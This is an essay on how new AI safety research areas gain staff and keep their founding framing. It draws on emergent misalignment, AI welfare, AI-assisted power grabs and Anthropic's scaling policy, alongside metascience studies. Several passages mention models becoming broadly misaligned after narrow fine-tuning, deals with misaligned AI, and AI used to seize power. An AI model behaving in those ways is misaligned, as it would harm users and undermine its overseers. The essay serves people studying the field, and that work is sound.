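Among the new problems, the welfare of AI systems is the hardest to date. Reports in 2024 urged AI companies to prepare for the possibility that their systems have interests that matter morally, and Anthropic hired its first researcher on the subject that year. But academics had been writing about the legal rights of robots and computers since at least the early 1980s. This literature developed separately in law, philosophy and the study of how people treat machines, and writers in one strand often seem not to have known of the others. The number of publications began to grow quickly around 2000.

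So this area has no gap between a first group and a second one. Several groups had published long before 2024, and for most of that time the area had few institutions of its own and almost no one working on it as a main job. Several people independently named the area, but that did not bring in staff. The wait for ten full-time people would be more than 40 years if counted from the early 1980s. It might be as little as two years if counted from 2024, though nobody seems to have published a headcount.

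One change in 2024 was that AI companies and AI safety funders began to take an interest. Besides Anthropic's hire, a nonprofit, Eleos AI Research, is now devoted to the subject, and Longview Philanthropy has made grants for work on whether digital systems could be sentient. At least one person has planned an organisation to bring more people in, which suggests that no such organisation existed yet. The field does not look crowded, and in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill still counted it among the neglected subjects.

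People who do not care about AI welfare for its own sake may yet support work on it. MacAskill proposes giving AI systems income and decent treatment so that a misaligned one has something to lose by rebelling, and paying those that reveal they are misaligned. A company might fund research on such measures to protect itself. Its researchers would then be working on something very close to AI welfare, even if the company called it safety.

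### Using AI to seize power

In April 2025 Forethought, the small research nonprofit where MacAskill works, published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Only about eighteen months have passed since then, and this case has the least public information about hiring, grants and fellowships.

The best available evidence gives only an upper limit on how many people worked solely on AI-assisted power grabs. In September 2025, five months after the report, McAleese's list had eight people at Forethought and two at Formation Research, a new group that studies how a bad state of affairs could become permanent. Not all ten worked only on that problem. Over the following months, MacAskill and his colleagues also worked on AI character, deals with misaligned AI, what a good society after superintelligence might look like, and population ethics. The list may miss people elsewhere,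 such as university lawyers or staff at an AI company, but the dedicated group was probably well under ten.

By February 2026, ten months after the report, MacAskill still counted anti-coup work among the neglected problems. He wants more people to work on it, which gives him a reason to call it neglected, but he is also well placed to know who already does.

Some work on preventing coups may go on under other names. MacAskill argues that an AI system's character matters most in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis or a power grab. Someone at an AI company who decides how a model should respond to an illegal order from a general is helping to prevent coups, but no count of the area would include them, so the area could look emptier than it is. The unclear boundary also makes the area hard to join, because a job-seeker searching for work on coup prevention would not find these posts.

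### The four records side by side

The table gives the number of months from each start date. "Unknown" marks a missing date, and the event itself may well have happened.

| Months until | Dangerous-capability tests (from July 2022) | Emergent misalignment (from February 2025) | AI welfare (from 2024) | AI-assisted power grabs (from April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group publishes | 10, with an author from ARC | 4 | others had published long before | unknown |
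| Dedicated funding call | 17 at the latest | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Fellows work on it | 2 at the latest | 4 at the latest | unknown | unknown |
| Ten full-time people | about 14 | unknown, perhaps ten in part-time equivalents | unknown | unknown, probably more than 5 |
| Fifty full-time people | 22 to 38 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Followers published papers on emergent misalignment sooner than on dangerous-capability tests, but only the tests are known to have produced fifty jobs. The milestones in the table also do not always happen in the same order. MATS fellows joined Barnes before a second group had published on dangerous-capability tests, while two of the fellows who took up emergent misalignment were part of the second group to publish on it. Fellows can join this early because mentors choose their own projects, so a new problem needs only one willing mentor, not a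 special programme. The early fellows also started sooner than the four to nine months that a fellowship's calendar would suggest, because they were already enrolled or about to start when the problem came up.

The four areas also differ in age, so some of the blanks are uninformative. In November 2026 the power-grab report was 19 months old. By the estimates above, dangerous-capability testing had not reached fifty people at that age, so it is too early to call anti-coup work slow for not having reached fifty. The time taken to reach ten people is a fairer comparison. Dangerous-capability testing took about 14 months, with a government's help. Ten months after the power-grab report, MacAskill still described anti-coup work as neglected.

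### Cheap experiments and rich buyers

One explanation for the differences is that people follow quickly when they can reproduce a result cheaply with skills they already have. Emergent misalignment fits this explanation well, because thousands of people know how to fine-tune a language model (give an existing model some extra training) and could see a result on one rented processor within an hour. Work on Barnes's early tests was much harder to join. A person had to simulate the outside world for each run, companies owned the best models, and publishing some of the results might have helped somebody do harm. ARC's staff sometimes chose not to publish a line of work for that last reason, so outsiders could not always have reproduced it even with the money.

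Government work later lowered these barriers. AI companies agreed to give the taskforce deep access to their models, and in May 2024 the taskforce's successor released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Nothing comparable exists for AI welfare or coups. No half-hour experiment can show whether a model has feelings, and researchers cannot test an army's safeguards against a real coup.

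However, people do not take up a problem just because it needs few resources. In the comments on Barnes's hiring post, one person proposed a standard benchmark for value learning, in which an AI system would watch people play video games and work out what they were trying to achieve. Another commenter pointed out that suitable recordings of human players already existed and that several papers had done something similar with artificial players. The work would have needed few resources, but by that commenter's account, few people still found the question interesting, and most researchers in the area had moved on to language models. Barnes said she was unlikely to make it a priority because she did not expect advanced AI to have trouble learning what people value.

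Emergent misalignment had two advantages over this proposal. It concerned the kind of model people were already using, and it was a surprise. Evans says his team surveyed people by describing the experiment without its result, and the respondents did not predict it. Turner and colleagues also took the survey as a sign of gaps in the field's understanding. A cheap experiment with a surprising result gives each newcomer a good chance of an interesting paper. Kitcher's prize-seekers look for a similar opportunity when they seek a method that few others are using.

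The other explanation is that an area fills when a well-funded customer wants the work. This explains the growth in jobs better than the growth in papers. For a year, Barnes's team was a handful of people within ARC. The British government then committed £100 million to its taskforce, and within four months of Hogarth's arrival his researchers had, by his measure, 50 times the experience the department had started with. Governments are natural customers for evaluations because they want somebody other than AI companies to test the companies' models. The UK institute also helped fund Barnes's organisation, METR, in addition to its own work.

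Emergent misalignment seems to have attracted no such buyer. It didn't need one, because most of the people who followed up on it already had salaries or fellowships. That may be why it led to papers but not to an area that employs people.

Work on preventing AI-assisted coups has the opposite difficulty. It would suit lawyers, soldiers and officials, but somebody would need to pay them. The richest potential funders are governments and AI companies, whose leaders would also be in the best position to seize power, so they have mixed motives at best for paying people to stop them. METR refuses donations from AI companies to stay independent, and an anti-coup group might need to be at least as careful about governments. That leaves philanthropists, who have plenty of money but, as earlier interviews suggest, few people to decide where it should go.

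Both explanations were devised after looking at the four cases, so it is not surprising that they fit. McAleese's list is a slightly better test of the buyer explanation, because he did not choose its entries for this purpose. It includes 20 technical organisations founded in 2024 or 2025. In September 2025, twelve of them had three people or fewer, and only three had at least ten. The largest, with 29 people, was Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and can raise money from investors. But the next largest, Transluce, with 15, is a nonprofit. A paying market seems to help, but an organisation can grow without one if donors support it enough.

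### Quick followers and missing founders

The argument that followers shrink the reward for starting an area first works only if someone else would have started the area soon. The table could mislead on this point, because the area that attracted papers fastest may be the one someone else would have taken longest to start.

Someone else could easily have started work on dangerous-capability tests if Barnes had not. A commenter told her in 2022 that José Orallo's group in Valencia, which had links to a centre in Cambridge, was interested in exactly the same questions. Less than a year later, a government with £100 million was hiring. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made ministers nervous, and they would probably have wanted somebody to test the models even if Barnes had written nothing. If so, she brought the area forward by about a year.

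But the government's team was not independent of hers. The taskforce named Barnes's group, then called ARC Evals, as a partner in its first progress report, put Christiano on its advisory board, and hired researchers who had co-written the Shevlane paper. Its original aim was to strengthen the country's AI capability, and it turned towards evaluations during 2023. Without ARC's example, ministers might have spent the same money on a different kind of safety work. One year is therefore a plausible minimum for her head start, and nobody can say how much longer it might have been.

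There is no obvious candidate for who else would have started research on emergent misalignment. Evans knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect, and his team found it by accident while studying something else. Thousands of people fine-tune models, so someone else might have noticed it within months. In the summer of 2026 Evans told Qureshi that Anthropic had recently found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained to obey every request, including harmful ones. That could be a sign that a company would eventually have discovered the effect without the paper, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic's researchers already knew what to look for.

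Within four months of Betley's paper, two independent groups had published on the effect it reported, putting the idea to use sooner than a slower field would have. If nobody else was about to find the effect, this quick follow-up made the paper more valuable.

### Problems that nobody joined

Nobody would have chosen these four cases if they had remained one person's blog post. Even the one with the fewest people working on it has an organisation behind it and a place on MacAskill's list. A problem that is named but then ignored usually leaves nothing to count, and people later forget it.

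This bias could be large. Suppose researchers propose ten new problems a year, three attract a second group within six months, and the other seven attract nobody. Someone looking back a few years later would probably find only the three and conclude that new problems take about six months to attract a second group. But the founder of the next problem would have a 30% chance of being joined by a second group within six months, and otherwise might always work on it alone.

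McAleese's list includes a few areas of this sort because he counted organisations of one or two people. Seven of his 17 technical categories contain a single organisation each, with 20 people in total. One category, safety for AI designed like a human brain, has consisted of Stephen Byrnes alone since 2021. Another, provably safe AI, has one person. The evaluations category has 100 people in three organisations.

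These categories are rough. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the working that a reasoning model writes out, has one small organisation in the list, but AI companies work on it too. The only forecasting organisation among the technical groups is also listed among the non-technical ones. Still, if seven of 17 areas have a single organisation, a name and a full-time founder may not be enough for an area to attract more organisations.

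Even this list probably understates how often safety organisations close. Only three of its 70 technical organisations have closed, which is very few for a set made up largely of small groups with short-term funding. It seems likelier that McAleese missed groups that had already closed than that such groups hardly ever fail.

A fairer study would start with all the ideas proposed in a given year, whether or not they caught on, and then look for people who followed up on each. The proposals would come from forum posts and funders' lists of wanted projects. For 2022, they would include Barnes's call for contractors and the video-game benchmark that a reader suggested in a comment on her next post.

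## What publication and grant data from other sciences show

Nobody has made such a list for AI safety, but economists and sociologists have studied parts of the same problem in older sciences, using grant records and citation databases that cover far more people than AI safety has ever employed. Their work bears on how readily researchers move to a new topic, how much a team loses by arriving second, and how long a field's earliest papers keep their influence.

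### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to make a biomedical researcher change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls. According to Myers's summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), each call sets aside $2 million to $3 million for one narrow subject, such as opioid abuse therapy or pediatric brain tumours. NIH staff told him that they use the calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and the director of its mental-health institute listed opening up neglected fields as one purpose. A funder who wants people to work on a new AI safety problem has much the same aim.

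Myers paired about 140,000 scientists with the grant calls they could have applied to, making 20 million pairs, and checked which pairs led to an application. A text-matching program scored how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to topics that few papers mention. About one pair in 1,800 led to an application, so the average call drew fewer than 80 applicants.

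Calls for research mostly attract scientists who already work on similar topics, and closeness of topic mattered much more than money. In one version of the analysis, a scientist's average chance of entering a given call was about 5.5 in 10,000. Increasing the call's funding by one standard deviation added about 4 in 10,000, while increasing its closeness to the scientist's past work by one standard deviation added about 17.5 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), puts the effect of being in the top 1% for closeness at roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

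Comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much more grant money a scientist would need to change direction. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and a slightly less similar one would be a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. He estimates that she would need about four times as much expected grant money to be as willing to do the HIV-related project as the dengue trial, though most outsiders would hardly notice the difference between them.

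The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra money at $1 million a year, which implies that the scientist started with about a third of that. In his 2019 summary, Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, a size he often saw in his data. That is twice the upper end of a typical first grant under Coefficient Giving's old governance call. These amounts are rough, since the published article's abstract gives no dollar figure and describes the costs of switching only as large.

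Scientists were also less likely to apply to calls where they expected many rivals. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected competition lowered the chance of applying by about 5 in 10,000, slightly more than a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it. This is some evidence that real scientists behave like Kitcher's prize-seekers, although here they were competing for funding rather than credit.

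Winning a targeted grant changed what people worked on. NIH reviewers score proposals grouped by scientific topic, but separate institutes fund them, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of funding because their institutes' budgets differ. Myers used this to compare winners and losers of similar quality. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. That fading may not be a serious drawback for AI safety. If human-level AI could arrive in three to five years, as MacAskill thinks possible, a four-year change of topic is long enough, but an area that needs people for decades would have to keep funding them.

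Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But in six comparisons in his online appendix, he found no clear difference in the standing of the journals in which winners of targeted and ordinary grants published.

These prices may not apply well to other fields. The applications in his comparison of winners and losers date from around 2004, and the scientists ran biomedical laboratories, where one piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000. His estimate also combines the cost of equipment with what he calls intangible costs, such as a preference for familiar work and the difficulty of judging ideas outside one's training. This makes comparison with AI safety harder, because the equipment there is often a rented graphics processor but habits of mind may be just as hard to change.

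### How good is the work of people who move?

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their past work and how much impact the new work had. According to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, they used 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. Impact fell steeply as researchers moved further. The penalty appeared in every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over time. *Nature* responded with an editorial that called for more encouragement of researchers who explore new fields.

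This is a problem for the argument that followers shrink the founder's reward. If fifty people move into a new area from distant ones, their work there may have much less impact than their old work did, so a headcount could overstate how well staffed the area is. The founder's head start would then be longer than it appears from the dates of other people's first papers.

The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, commissioned a review of an earlier draft, which Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The anonymous reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method. But in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer thought that the draft didn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the pattern. A paper far from its author's old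 field may take longer to find readers. The reviewer also questioned using journals instead of fields to measure how far people had moved.

The complaint about benefits seems the most important one for founders. Impact per paper is the wrong measure if the alternative is an empty area. Suppose a researcher's papers in a crowded field are worth 10 units each, but only 4 after subtracting the value of similar work her colleagues would have done anyway. If moving to an empty area halves the quality of her papers but nobody else would write them, each one adds 5 units, so she does more good despite the pivot penalty.

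COVID-19 provides the best test of what happens when many scientists move into a new area at once. *How has COVID-19 shaped scientists and the future of science*, an earlier analysis by the same group, covered 89,000 papers on the disease from 2020. About 67% of the scientists who wrote them had no earlier research relevant to it. Even those with relevant earlier work moved further from it than they normally would. Senior scientists who had published a lot were the most likely to switch. One might expect the opposite in AI safety, where junior researchers are the ones looking for a problem to work on.

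Grants had little to do with the shift to COVID-19 research. Funding in 2020 tended to support work close to what scientists already did, and COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to name a funder at all. Myers estimated that scientists would need a fourfold increase in funding to make a tiny change of topic. Two years after he published that estimate as a working paper, tens of thousands of people made a large change without such an increase. This was probably because the pandemic stopped other laboratory work, made journals eager for papers on one subject, and gave people an obvious reason to help. So his estimate probably describes normal times, and a sudden alarm can move people with far less money. AI safety has had a few such alarms, including ChatGPT.

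Hill's team found that in COVID-19 research too, papers had less impact the further researchers moved from their earlier work. The field was also crowded. An article in Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that a search of one preprint archive for the virus together with the receptor it uses to enter cells found more than 1,400 papers. Hundreds were about how to block that entry, and dozens, many with nearly the same title, were about one unusual type of antibody. Some repetition is useful because it shows whether a finding holds up, but according to the article, part of this repetition was unnecessary. The article also attributes some bad work to newcomers, such as a paper by people who were not epidemiologists suggesting that a tuberculosis vaccine might protect against COVID-19.

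Many researchers can therefore move into a new problem within months and still cluster on its most obvious parts. A founder who is good at listing neglected questions could then add a lot, even without a head start, by spreading out people who would have come anyway.

### Losing a race to a result

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied what teams lose when rivals beat them to a discovery. They chose structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, because teams deposit their structures in a standard form in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein could therefore find separate teams that solved the same structure and see which was first.

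Scooped teams were less likely to publish in top journals and got 21% fewer citations. In an October 2023 draft, Hill and Stein also report that these teams were 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and note that races to publish first are not winner-take-all.

If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's gets 79, or 44% of the total. A team that enters an evenly matched race can therefore expect about 90 citations, compared with 50 if all the credit went to the winner, as under Strevens's priority rule. On these numbers, rivals deter entry much less than the models of credit assume, and people should be fairly willing to join an area where somebody else already has a lead.

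The penalty for being beaten may be larger than 21%, because every beaten team in the data had come close enough to finishing to have a structure to deposit. Teams that hear of a rival and give up before then probably never appear in the archive, and they lose all the work they put in.

In a companion study, as the law-review site Jotwell describes it, Hill and Stein estimated how much reputation each protein structure would bring, using facts known beforehand such as the type of protein and the earlier papers on it. The more promising structures drew more researchers, who rushed their work. This is good evidence that scientists fill valuable gaps without a founder, at least when they can see the gaps. It is also evidence that filling a gap quickly lowers the quality of the work, which the simple form of the argument about followers leaves out.

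### Being first with a framing is different

Because a protein has one structure, the public learns the same shape whichever team solves it first. Without the faster team, the result might have come a few months later. Being first therefore benefits the public mainly by making the result available sooner. The rest of what the winner gains is credit that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

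Priority for a framing works differently from priority for a result, because the next team might have framed the area another way. Betley's team, for example, was first to show that narrow training on insecure code can make a model misbehave broadly. It was also first with a framing, which included the name "emergent misalignment" and the practice of measuring the effect by how often a model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to its training. Another team that found the same behaviour might have called it a data-cleaning problem and counted how many bad examples a company can tolerate. The result would have been the same, but the next dozen papers might have been different.

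So the 21% in Hill and Stein's study gives little evidence about the framing part of the premium. It measures how scientists share out credit when they already agree on the question, as they do when racing to solve the structure of a known protein.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether a framing has lasted. A paper can mention the founding work in its first sentence and then study something else, or cite it only to reject it. A framing can also survive without citations once people stop noticing that somebody chose it, which MacAskill thinks happened to early ideas about misaligned AI. The studies in the rest of this section mostly count citations or papers, so they measure attention. A framing probably needs attention to last, but attention is not enough.

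### Early papers and later ones

*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008), by the physicist Mark Newman, tested whether a field's earliest papers get more than their share of citations. In theory, papers attract citations partly because they already have some, so the first ones start collecting sooner and keep their lead. Newman found the effect in some fields, at about the predicted strength. He remarked that a cynical researcher who wanted citations in such a field would do better to write its first paper than its best one.

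Other areas showed no effect. Newman tentatively suggested that these were not the self-contained fields the theory requires. Even where the effect was strong, a few later papers did far better than expected from their publication dates. He suggested that people looking for real breakthroughs might do well to watch for those papers.

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) gives a simple version of the theory. Each new citation goes to a new paper with a fixed probability, *ρ*, and otherwise to an existing paper with a chance proportional to the citations it already has. This is the urn again, except that a ball of a new colour is occasionally added. If *ρ* is 0.1, the founding paper collects about ten citations on average before any other paper gets its first. That lead compounds, and the founding paper ends up with about 1/*ρ* times the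 citations that the trend among the other papers would imply, or ten times in this example.

The same paper checks this on research about scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have a huge number of links. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert started the topic with a single paper, and 692 later papers have the phrase in their titles. From the spread of citations among these papers, *ρ* should be about 0.11, so the first paper should have about 9.5 times as many citations as the trend line gives it, and it actually has 9.78 times as many.

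The fit is impressive, but it covers only one topic, and the calculation needs a topic that clearly starts with one paper. The founding paper had 11,982 citations. Even if all 692 later papers on the topic cited it, they account for under 6% of that total. The rest came from papers about something else. Some of those will have used the idea, but many must have cited the paper only as background. A founding paper can therefore be cited thousands of times while only hundreds of papers work within its framing.

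Comparing papers on nearly the same thing is one way to find out how much of the first paper's lead comes from its date and how much from its quality. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) matched pairs of similar physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and compared the difference in publication year with the difference in citations. The earlier paper tended to have more citations, and the study attributes the citation gap between men and women to this advantage. The matching removes the most obvious alternative explanation, that early papers do well because they are about better topics. It doesn't prove that the date was the cause, because the earlier of two similar papers may also be the more original one.

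### Large fields and their old favourites

The studies of early papers offer little evidence about what happens when thousands of people enter a field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They concluded that a flood of papers entrenches a field's existing canon instead of replacing its central ideas. In subjects with many papers a year, researchers have trouble getting published, read and cited unless they refer to already famous work.

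Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) gives an explanation, which is that researchers who can't judge every new paper on its merits compare it with what they already know, and an original idea is hard to notice among so many competing ones.

This could happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that everybody reads 200 papers a year, chosen at random. Two colleagues will have about 40 new papers in common if their field publishes 1,000 a year, but usually none if it publishes 100,000. In the larger field, any paper they discuss together will usually have to be an older one that both read as students. People do not choose their reading at random, but much of what steers them (citations, reputation, a supervisor's list) also favours older work.

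If Chu and Evans are right, an influx of followers shortens a founder's head start but also makes the founder's paper harder to displace. This is consistent with Myers and Hill, who find that entering an area takes money or lowers the quality of a scientist's work. Newcomers establish themselves partly by citing the field's canon.

But field size may not be the cause. In the supplement to their article, Chu and Evans say they can't rule out another explanation, that fields settle on a canon as they age. A small new field may try several lines of inquiry until it finds a productive one, and that success then attracts people. In that case the canon causes the growth, and older papers stay the most cited because they were good.

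This difference matters to anyone who dislikes an area's first framing. If crowds lock in the canon, a rush of fast followers could entrench a bad framing within a year or two. If good ideas attract the crowds, the framing has probably passed some kind of test by the time hundreds of people have joined. Neither explanation fits Newman's evidence well, since some of the areas he studied showed no first-mover effect at all.

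In a 2021 post also titled *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, a blogger found the hypothesis sadly plausible but made an exception for new tools. According to the post, tools spread fast even in large fields if a small laboratory can check for itself that they work, as happened with CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. New theories spread much less easily. If that is right, people who join a crowded area late can change its methods more easily than its understanding of the problem. For example, they may get a better benchmark adopted within a year but never have their better account of what the benchmark is for considered.

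### After a leading scientist dies

Besides writing the first paper, founders referee, recommend and hire, and their presence may protect a framing as much as citations do. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by looking at what happened to research areas in the life sciences when a star scientist died early.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the area, and people who had never worked with the star published more. An earlier working-paper version of the study reports that this rise averaged 8.6% and that many of the newcomers had not been active in the area before. The newcomers' papers drew on a different body of earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge the leadership of a field while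 the star is alive.

This is stronger evidence than citation counts that early leaders keep a framing in place, because a death is a sudden change that has little to do with how good the leader's ideas were. The outsiders also drew on different sources, which is close to what a change of framing would look like. But the 8.6% increase is small. An area that had been getting 100 papers a year from outsiders would get about 109. The effect also varied between areas, since outsiders entered only where people were reasonably open to foreign ideas. Where the star's allies still controlled money or journals, they may have protected the old approach after the star's death.

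Three differences could reconcile Azoulay's finding that newcomers do unusually well with the pivot penalty, in which they do badly. First, Azoulay's newcomers may have moved only a short distance, since an outsider to one small area can come from a neighbouring one. Myers reads the result that way in the appendix to his own study. Second, they choose when to move, whereas Hill's data include everyone who moves for any reason. Third, the two findings concern different parts of the distribution. Work by people who move a long way can be worse on average and still produce a disproportionate share of the hits when those people pick the right opportunity.

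The working paper concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position a bit too long. If so, a founder who wants to do good might count the persistence of their framing as a benefit when some of it is harm, because the area would have moved on to better questions sooner with somebody less eminent in charge.

### Whether AI tools narrow what people study

Early evidence suggests that AI tools favour established fields over new ideas, although they could change the findings above by making it easier to learn a new subject. The evidence comes from a study of 41 million papers that James Evans, who co-wrote the study of large fields, published with colleagues in *Nature* in January 2026. As FQxI's *Risky Business* reports it, they used a language model to identify papers in which AI had played a part. Researchers who used AI published over three times as many articles as those who did not,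 and their careers advanced faster.

The comparison can't show that AI caused either difference. Ambitious people may take up new tools sooner, and AI works best in established fields, where there is already plenty of data. The second explanation would still put new areas at a disadvantage, because researchers who want to use the tools have a reason to stay where the data are.

This matches how Chen's agents kept returning to the same few methods. In both cases the tools made familiar work easier without stopping anyone from trying something new. People rewarded for each paper, and agents with a score to raise, then did more of the familiar work. So AI tools could lower the price that Myers measured for entering an area with a name and a good test set, but do nothing for an area that has neither.

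A secondhand summary of one study is thin support for these claims, and the study's 41 million papers cannot include much work by the AI agents of 2026. Agents that can read a new literature in an afternoon may also reduce the non-financial barriers to switching fields.

### How much carries over to AI safety

Moving people to a new area probably costs less in AI safety than in biomedicine, at least for juniors. A recent graduate has no laboratory to re-equip and few past papers to move away from, and hundreds of recent graduates fail to get fellowship places every year. Myers's results look more relevant to senior people. An established interpretability researcher has tools, students and a reputation that lose value in another area, and new areas most need senior supervisors. If a call mostly reaches people whose work is already close to its subject, the easiest way to staff a new area quickly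 is to describe it so that it overlaps with an existing one.

A founder therefore has to choose how to describe a new area. AI-assisted coups could be described as a problem about model behaviour, which engineers could start on immediately, or about constitutional checks on armies, for which the natural recruits are lawyers and officers. The first description will probably attract people faster, but it may not be the better one, and a founder who wants followers has an incentive not to check.

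Chu and Evans's worry applies less well to a small area. If 70 people each write two papers a year, they produce 140, and a conscientious newcomer can read them all. A rival to the first framing can still get a hearing. But the area's boundary is hard to draw, because much AI safety work also competes for attention in machine learning, where a new safety paper is one of a great many that month. A founder may easily persuade colleagues inside the area while everybody else keeps citing the one paper they have heard of.

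Newman's condition that a field be self-contained will often not be met either. Research on the welfare of AI systems grew out of law, philosophy and studies of how people treat machines, with no single first paper. Newman's results suggest that early papers in such areas may have little or no advantage.

Preprints and forums make first-mover advantage harder to measure in AI safety. Forum posts seldom enter citation databases. Someone applying Newman's method to dangerous-capability evaluations would probably take Shevlane's 2023 paper as the start and miss Barnes's post from ten months earlier, which already described the tests and advertised jobs running them. The analysis would then credit a fast follower with the first mover's lead. Quick publication also shortens races, since a team can read a rival's result the day it is finished. AI safety has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank,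 so nobody can count the researchers who were a month from a rival's finding and dropped the work.

The scientists in these studies mostly needed publications to keep their jobs, whereas many people in AI safety would sincerely say they care more about whether the problem gets solved. For them, being scooped is close to good news, so they should be less afraid of joining an area with an established leader. They should also be less drawn to empty areas, which attract credit-seekers mainly because there is nobody to share the credit with. Kitcher's high-minded chemists all chose the same method, X-rays. A field with many such people could move quickly into areas others have opened and still leave gaps open for longer than structural biologists would.

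The study by Azoulay's group has no counterpart in AI safety. Founders sometimes leave an area for a company or a different problem, and researchers could compare what newcomers publish before and after a founder leaves. But people tend to leave when they think an area is finished or stuck, so a change after a departure would be much harder to interpret than a change after a death.

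## Which early framings in AI safety lasted and which were dropped

Citation counts can show that researchers still pay attention to an area's founders, but not why the founders' framing lasted. It may have lasted because it was first, so people learned it, built on it and never had a strong enough reason to leave, or because it was good enough that newcomers who thought the problem through for themselves would have chosen it anyway. AI safety has too few areas for a statistical comparison, but four questions about the history of a single framing can serve as a weaker test.

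- *Did it survive contrary evidence?* People who keep a framing after its own supporters have reported that it failed probably have some reason other than its merits.
- *Did people know of alternatives that nobody funded?* Beating well-funded rivals is better evidence of quality than never having had any.
- *What would switching cost?* If leaving is expensive, people will put up with a mediocre framing. If leaving is cheap and they stay anyway, they probably like it.
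- *Do outsiders frame the problem differently?* People who come to a problem from another discipline are the closest thing to newcomers who choose independently. If they arrive at the same framing, that counts in its favour.

Deciding whether a framing lasted takes judgement, and the answers can conflict. People can keep a framing's name while dropping most of what it stood for, so it helps to check each part separately.

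### Company policies that tie safeguards to thresholds

METR credits itself, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), with introducing frontier safety policies in 2023. In these documents, AI companies set out how they will keep the risks from their most advanced models acceptable. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would have to bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic numbered the sets of safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank until it better understood what such models would be like. Under the original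 wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that laws would eventually follow, and both happened. According to METR's 2024 edition of the same report, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies of their own before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish one. Four more companies joined later. METR's December 2025 edition lists 12 companies with a published policy, so eight of the 20 had still not published one as agreed. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for developers of the most advanced models to write and publish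 a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic claims some of the credit for this, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, agree that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the rules.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and a more powerful model is available before such trials finish. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites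 a report by the think tank RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The table shows what happened to the main parts of the policy.

| Part of the policy | After February 2026 |
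|---|---|
| A public document linking abilities to safeguards | Anthropic keeps it, and laws now ask for something similar |
| Numbered safety levels | ASL-3 protections stay, and the higher levels disappear |
| Implied pledge to pause | Anthropic drops it |
| Security against state-level thieves | It becomes a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Threshold for automated AI research | Anthropic replaces two thresholds with one |

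Anthropic also added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says the company saw no sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

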